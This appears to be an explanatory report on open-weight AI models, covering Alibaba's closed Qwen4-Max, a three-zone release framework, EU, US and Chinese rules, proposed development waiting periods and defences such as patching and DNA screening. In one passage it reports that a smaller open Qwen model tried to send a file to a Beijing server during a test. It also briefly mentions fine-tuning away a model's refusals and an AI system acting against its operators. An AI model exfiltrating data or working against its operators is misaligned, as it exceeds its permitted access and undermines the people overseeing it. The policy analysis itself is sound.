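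Nvidia had chips to sell, and other signatories also had interests of their own. DoorDash was using 25 families of Chinese models when it signed. Replit, which builds programming tools on other companies' models, told Forlini that it would welcome the price pressure from China. OpenAI had reason to fear government control over releases, since the administration had effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June. Because both sides had so much at stake, their motives are a poor guide to who was right. Tests and incident records can help show whether open models benefit defenders more than attackers.

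### Alibaba keeps its best model closed

On 16 November 2026, Alibaba released Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights. Its predecessor, Qwen3.8-Max, had come out only in August and was the first Max model with open weights, according to a Korean article, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported that Alibaba promised to publish smaller Qwen4 models. In April, Meta had also introduced a model without downloadable weights, Muse Spark, after years of publishing Llama.

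Xu and colleagues offer an economic explanation for such changes. In their model, a developer sets a fee and a level of openness, and a customer then spends time adapting the developer's technology to its own product. Openness makes this work easier, but it also helps the customer switch to a rival that arrives later. The customer's experience with the first developer's technology discourages switching, because some of it would be useless afterward. The developer's best strategy depends on how valuable that experience is.

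| Value of experience with one model | Fee | Openness | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Full | Earn as much as possible before the customer leaves |
| Medium | High | Restricted | Make it harder to leave |
| High | Low | Partial | Build up experience so that the customer stays |

Alibaba became less open and cut its price for input tokens by 25%. This roughly matches a move from the first row to the last, except that the customer in this model always pays a fee, whereas Airbnb paid Alibaba nothing.

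Safety may also have influenced Alibaba's decision to withhold Qwen4-Max's weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba removed training data meant to improve attack skills and added training against chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. In October the AI company Cohere had said that a smaller open Qwen model tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test. Keeping Qwen4-Max on its own servers lets Alibaba monitor its use and fix such faults for all users at once.

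Alibaba's decision does little to limit misuse as long as other developers publish models that are about as good. Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro earlier that month. On one coding test in Alibaba's charts, Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2 and Qwen4-Max scored 48.5.

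## Which rules and agreements could reduce these risks?

One company's caution does little to reduce these risks if its rivals aren't cautious too. A rule could apply to all of them, but it would have to cover developers in several countries and, for open models, take effect before the models are published.

### Three zones for open models

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI issued one of the most detailed proposals, a framework in which Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones.

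| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards | Publishes the weights with documentation, and watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting sites take further measures | Restricts access or releases the model in stages, for example to vetted researchers first |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends the release and reassesses the model |

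Publication matters most in the yellow zone, where the developer of a closed model can manage the risk by controlling access. A developer who publishes a model loses that control.

Tse and colleagues therefore want an open model to count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. In a hypothetical example, a closed model might need stronger protection once it can complete 20 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated network attack, and an open model once it can complete 12. The open model's limit is lower because a well-funded team could fine-tune the model to complete more steps, then share the altered copy with people who couldn't have made it themselves. The framework doesn't specify how much lower the limit should be, so each developer has to decide, and one that wants to publish its model has a reason to set the limit high.

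The limit also depends on how well society can cope. A model that is too dangerous to publish in August might be acceptable in December if most users have by then installed fixes for the flaws it could exploit. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 gave its partners time to test the model, but by this reasoning the right delay in a staged release depends on how quickly defenders can act on what the testers find.

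A less convincing part of the framework bases the amount of testing on how an open model compares with the best closed ones. A model ahead of them gets the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well behind gets a simplified evaluation. This spares small developers a lot of work. But closed models are improving so fast that an open model well behind them in 2027 could be more dangerous than any model available in 2026. The red lines would still apply to it, but a simplified evaluation might not reveal that it had crossed one.

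If a developer discovers after publication that its model belongs in the red zone, it has to rely on other people. Tse and colleagues suggest that hosting sites check the identity of people who download models and monitor how they use them. Developers can also put hidden marks in the weights, which help investigators trace altered copies. A determined person can get around these measures, so they would mostly affect casual users, and only if the largest sites took part.

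### What existing law says about open weights

The framework binds only companies that choose to adopt it. Laws and government orders have more force, but they treat open weights very differently.

| Rules | Who must comply | Foreign developers | Weights already published |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, with fewer duties for most open models | Covered, but hard to punish if they do no business in Europe | Regulators can demand withdrawal, but copies remain |
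| US executive order of June 2026 | Nobody, because the review is voluntary | Free to take part or not | No effect |
| China's draft export controls | Companies that export listed technologies from China | Not covered unless they export from China | Exempt |

The European Union's AI Act normally requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It exempts developers from this requirement if they publish the weights under a free and open licence and explain how the model is built and used. These developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

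This exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token, so a model that uses 104 billion weights per token, as Kimi K3 does, would cross this threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens. Above the threshold, the developer of an open model has to evaluate it, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the code focuses on safeguards before release and on warning later users about risks.

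The Act also applies to anyone who significantly changes a model's abilities or systemic risk, and gives them a developer's duties for the new version. The European Commission's guidelines say that such a change usually involves more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Removing a model's refusals is the modification that matters most for misuse, but it takes a tiny fraction of that computing power, so the rule mostly doesn't cover it.

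The United States has no comparable federal law. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, invites developers to let the government review models before release. Such a review is especially valuable for an open model, because developers can't fix a fault in every copy after release. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's permission, but only once the weights were public.

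The American government has more power over its own companies than a voluntary review suggests. In the same month, it effectively forced two of Anthropic's closed models off the market. It could not have done that to a model whose weights were already public, and it could not have ordered Z.ai to wait.

The day after the order, OpenAI proposed that Congress turn laws from California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then stop states from making their own rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI also wanted a stronger CAISI. A single federal law would be simpler for companies, but states could no longer respond if Congress were slow to update it.

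China could control releases by Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba much more directly than Europe or the United States can. AsiaOne reported in October 2026 that China's commerce ministry had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers running restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through an app or API. It exempts already-public technology and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports.

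Preventing misuse is only one of the draft's aims, and simplified licensing may be a formality. But a licence would give the government a chance to require safety tests before publication. Exempting technology that is already public makes sense because nobody can recall it, though the exemption also gives developers a reason to publish before the final list takes effect.

### From a petition to a waiting period

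In July 2026, AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition for a way to slow the industry. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories worried that AI would soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked for work on the technical tools and institutions that a slowdown would need, but not for an immediate slowdown.

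Anthropic's chief executive went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek an agreement with China. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time to make models more reliable. He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to show how a dangerous one might behave.

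At the end of September, the White House announced a voluntary accord in which six companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) noted that there were still no new laws by early December.

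Amodei published a more specific plan on 30 November. He wants a law that would require companies at or near the frontier to:

- assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally
- submit models to tests by the government or licensed outsiders
- give evaluators roughly the same access as employees
- wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones
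- hold back models whose safety and security haven't kept up with their abilities

The government could block both releases and internal use. In June, Amodei had written that regulators should have unsafe releases "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). An open-weight release can't be reversed, so the government would have to block it beforehand. The plan's tests before internal use would help, because they would happen well before a developer could publish the weights.

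Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas and keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness, even if they had followed the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Liability would be harder to apply to open models. If one person removes a model's safeguards and another uses the altered copy in an attack, it is still unclear how much blame belongs to the original developer.

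### How much would a 60 to 90 day wait slow things down?

The waiting period is the most original part of the plan. It would initially last 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it. During that time, the company could sell the new model but not use it to make future models more capable.

Suppose a new model lets a company do research 20% faster than the old one. During a 75-day wait, the company does research that would have taken 62.5 days with the new model, so the wait sets it back 12.5 days. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the wait sets the company back 37.5 days. The rule therefore delays the company only slightly while AI helps a little with research, and more when AI starts to speed up its own development.

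*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated the total effect with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. The table gives the median delays.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait required by law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait, as Anthropic has adopted | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

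These forecasts are very uncertain, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the rule by making five small improvements instead of one large one. An agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait, rather than with its immediate predecessor.

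Anthropic chose 14 days for itself, which shows how competition limits a voluntary measure. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the gap between the two figures to pressure from investors to keep pace with rivals. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14 days to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. Even the longer wait would add only months, whereas Amodei hoped for a year or two. The remaining time would have to come from still longer waits or from the government's power to block models.

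### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

David Sacks repeated his charge of "regulatory capture" against Amodei's plan, arguing that large AI companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but businesses that make small custom models cannot. If tests and evaluators cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a company with $20 million in annual revenue would go bankrupt.

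Exemptions can solve much of this problem. Amodei told Fortune in August that many of the rules Anthropic supports exempt less capable models, or companies with low revenue or low spending on training. His November plan covers only companies at or near the frontier, which leaves out nearly all the custom models Sacks mentioned.

Exemptions based on low revenue or spending would fit open models badly, though. An open developer may earn little because it gives its model away, and one that starts from another company's weights may spend little on training. If either published a model that was very good at hacking, its low revenue or spending wouldn't make the model safer. An exemption for models that lack dangerous abilities would be better, but someone has to test a model to know whether it qualifies. A cheap first test could settle most cases, and only models that do well on it would need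 the expensive tests.

Some sceptics also saw Anthropic's call in June for the option of a pause as a business strategy. It came just days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares, as Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* pointed out. But the waiting period would restrict Anthropic more than most companies, because it uses its own models so heavily in research. To guard against regulatory capture, lawmakers could keep the waiting period and examine the cost of the tests more closely.

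### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

A company is free to delay its own products, but competitors that agree to delay theirs may break antitrust law, which forbids them to restrict supply together. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Companies might not be able to defend such an agreement by showing that it makes people safer. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was unreasonable. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they defended a private agreement to wait 90 days by saying that racing is dangerous.

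Common testing standards are less likely to raise antitrust problems than a private agreement to delay releases, as long as companies don't use the standards to keep competitors out or to fix release dates. Companies may also jointly ask Congress to require a waiting period. If Congress did, each company would comply with the law separately and wouldn't need a private agreement. The antitrust problem is therefore a reason to prefer legislation, which would also bind companies that refuse to join an agreement.

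### How could anyone check?

Each company would want proof that its rivals were waiting too. Amodei proposes putting evaluators inside the companies, just as some regulators place staff inside banks. The evaluators could inspect records of which model worked on which project.

The difficult cases would be projects with more than one purpose. According to Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026), Anthropic lets its staff use a new model for safety and security work during its 14-day wait. This is sensible, since the point of waiting is to let safety work catch up. But if the model finds a fault in the software that trains other models, fixing it might make the next model both safer and more capable. An evaluator would have to decide whether to allow the fix, and a company under pressure would probably find many projects it could describe as safety work.

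Lifland supports waiting periods and evaluators, but thinks a cap on the computing power a company may use for AI research is more promising than blocking models that cross an ability threshold. Evaluators could measure computing power without agreeing on how dangerous a model is. They would still need to distinguish computing power used for research from computing power used to serve customers, since both run on the same chips. A cap could also hold back safety research unless the rules exempted it, and evaluators would then have to decide which borderline projects qualify.

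Evaluators inside an American company could settle most of these questions by talking to staff and reading records. They would learn much less about a foreign developer that did not let them in. They could test the weights it published, but could not find out whether it had used a more capable unpublished model to make those weights.

### If the leaders slow down and open models don't

A slowdown among the leading American companies would not automatically slow Moonshot or Z.ai. Whether it gave defenders more time would depend on how Moonshot and Z.ai make progress and on what the American companies delay.

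Suppose a leading company releases a model on day 0, and an open developer publishes an equally good one 120 days later. The table shows how a 90-day delay by the leader would change the time defenders have to fix flaws.

| What the leader does | If the open developer learns from the leader's outputs | If the open developer advances independently |
|---|---|---|
| Releases the model at once | 120 days | 120 days |
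| Finishes the model 90 days later | 120 days | 30 days |
| Finishes on time, but gives only vetted defenders access for 90 days | 210 days | 120 days |

The middle row is the risky one. If open developers don't need the leader's outputs, a slower leader cuts the warning defenders get before everyone has the new ability from 120 days to 30, which is too short for a fix that takes 90 days to write and install. If open developers do depend on the leader, defenders still get 120 days, but the danger arrives three months later. They could use those months to fix flaws that earlier models have already found.

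In reality, open developers probably do some of both. In general,

new time for defenders = old lag − leader's delay + open developer's resulting delay.

If a 90-day delay by the leader slowed the open developer by 45 days, defenders would have 75 days instead of 120. They would still be worse off, unless they used the leader's delay to prepare.

The bottom row avoids the loss because defenders get the model as soon as it is ready. A slowdown is safer for defenders if it delays general release, or the model's use in AI research, but not defenders' access. Under the waiting period in Amodei's plan, the company could give defenders the current model on the first day. But the wait would delay the next model, so defenders could still get less warning of its abilities.

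Restricted access also has limits. Vetted defenders would have to protect the model's outputs as well as their accounts, or an open developer could start copying the model early. Small organisations would still have to wait for others to find and fix the flaws in the software they use.

A long slowdown could also erase the American lead over China. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. If they went at half speed while Chinese developers continued at full speed, a six-month lead would be gone after a year and a twelve-month lead after two. Chinese open models, which American law could not slow, would then be at the frontier, so defenders would no longer have better tools than everyone else.

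Amodei would limit chip exports to extend the American lead. He also thinks the right choices could make the risks very small without stopping development. Lifland disagrees and expects low risk to require many years of slowdown, far more than the lead allows. He therefore wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate a deal with China. If the talks failed, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

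Lifland's arithmetic is hard to dispute if making advanced AI safe takes many years. If it takes one or two, Amodei's plan might be enough, but nobody knows which estimate is closer. Waiting periods, evaluators and better ways to measure risk would be useful next steps in either case. Small agreements could also help build trust. For example, Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

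Any agreement with China would also have to cover publishing models. If both countries slowed training but let companies publish whatever they had, the most dangerous models would still become available to everyone. China's proposed export licences could help enforce such an agreement within China. Without an agreement, American restrictions on open models would mainly affect American developers, and people could still download Chinese models.

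### Defences that work whoever releases the model

Some measures reduce the harm from a dangerous model no matter who made it or whether its weights are public. They would also help if someone stole a closed model or if an AI system acted against its operators' wishes.

Faster patching is the clearest example. After Project Glasswing, maintainers received thousands of reports but fixed only a few hundred of the flaws. By contrast, Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems while it delayed its next model, The Straits Times reports. That count is the company's own, and many of the issues may have been minor. But Anthropic had staff to spare, knew its software and could install each fix itself. Volunteers who maintain a small program that millions of people use also know their software, but they don't have spare staff and can't install the fixes for their users.

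Governments and large software users could help a lot by paying for maintainers' time. A vulnerability report is also more useful if it comes with a tested fix, which a capable model can often write. Automatic updates help get fixes installed, though hospitals and power companies can't always restart their machines when an update arrives. They need defences that protect them until they can install a fix, such as separating important machines from the rest of the network.

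Some security weaknesses take so long to fix that defenders need to know about them years before attackers can use them. VandeHei and Allen report that unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack still needs too much computing power to be practical. Cryptographers formed a group to review such discoveries, which gives them a chance to respond before someone finds a more practical attack or an open model can find the same weakness.

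Biological threats require different defences, because a vaccine can take years to develop and distribute. Someone who wants to build a dangerous virus usually needs DNA that matches parts of it, and many laboratories order DNA from companies that make it to a customer's design. These companies can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who is buying. If an order matches, an expert can ask what the DNA is for and refuse to ship it. Tse and colleagues give making these checks compulsory as an example of a measure that would let society tolerate more capable open models.

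When screening of DNA orders is voluntary, a company that skips it can be cheaper and faster than its competitors, because checks cost money and delay orders. Even if 19 out of 20 companies screen their orders, an attacker can still order from the twentieth. A legal requirement removes the advantage of skipping checks within a country, and the law could also require importers to buy from companies that meet the same standard. Governments have a better chance of enforcing this than of controlling copies of a model, because DNA is a physical product that someone has to make and deliver.

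Screening DNA orders can still fail. An attacker might split an order among several companies so that no piece looks dangerous, and the companies could detect this only by sharing information about their orders. AI tools can also design a protein that works like a known toxin but has a different sequence, so screening software has to predict what a sequence does as well as compare it with a list. Laboratories with their own DNA-making machines don't need to place orders, so the rules would have to cover those machines too.
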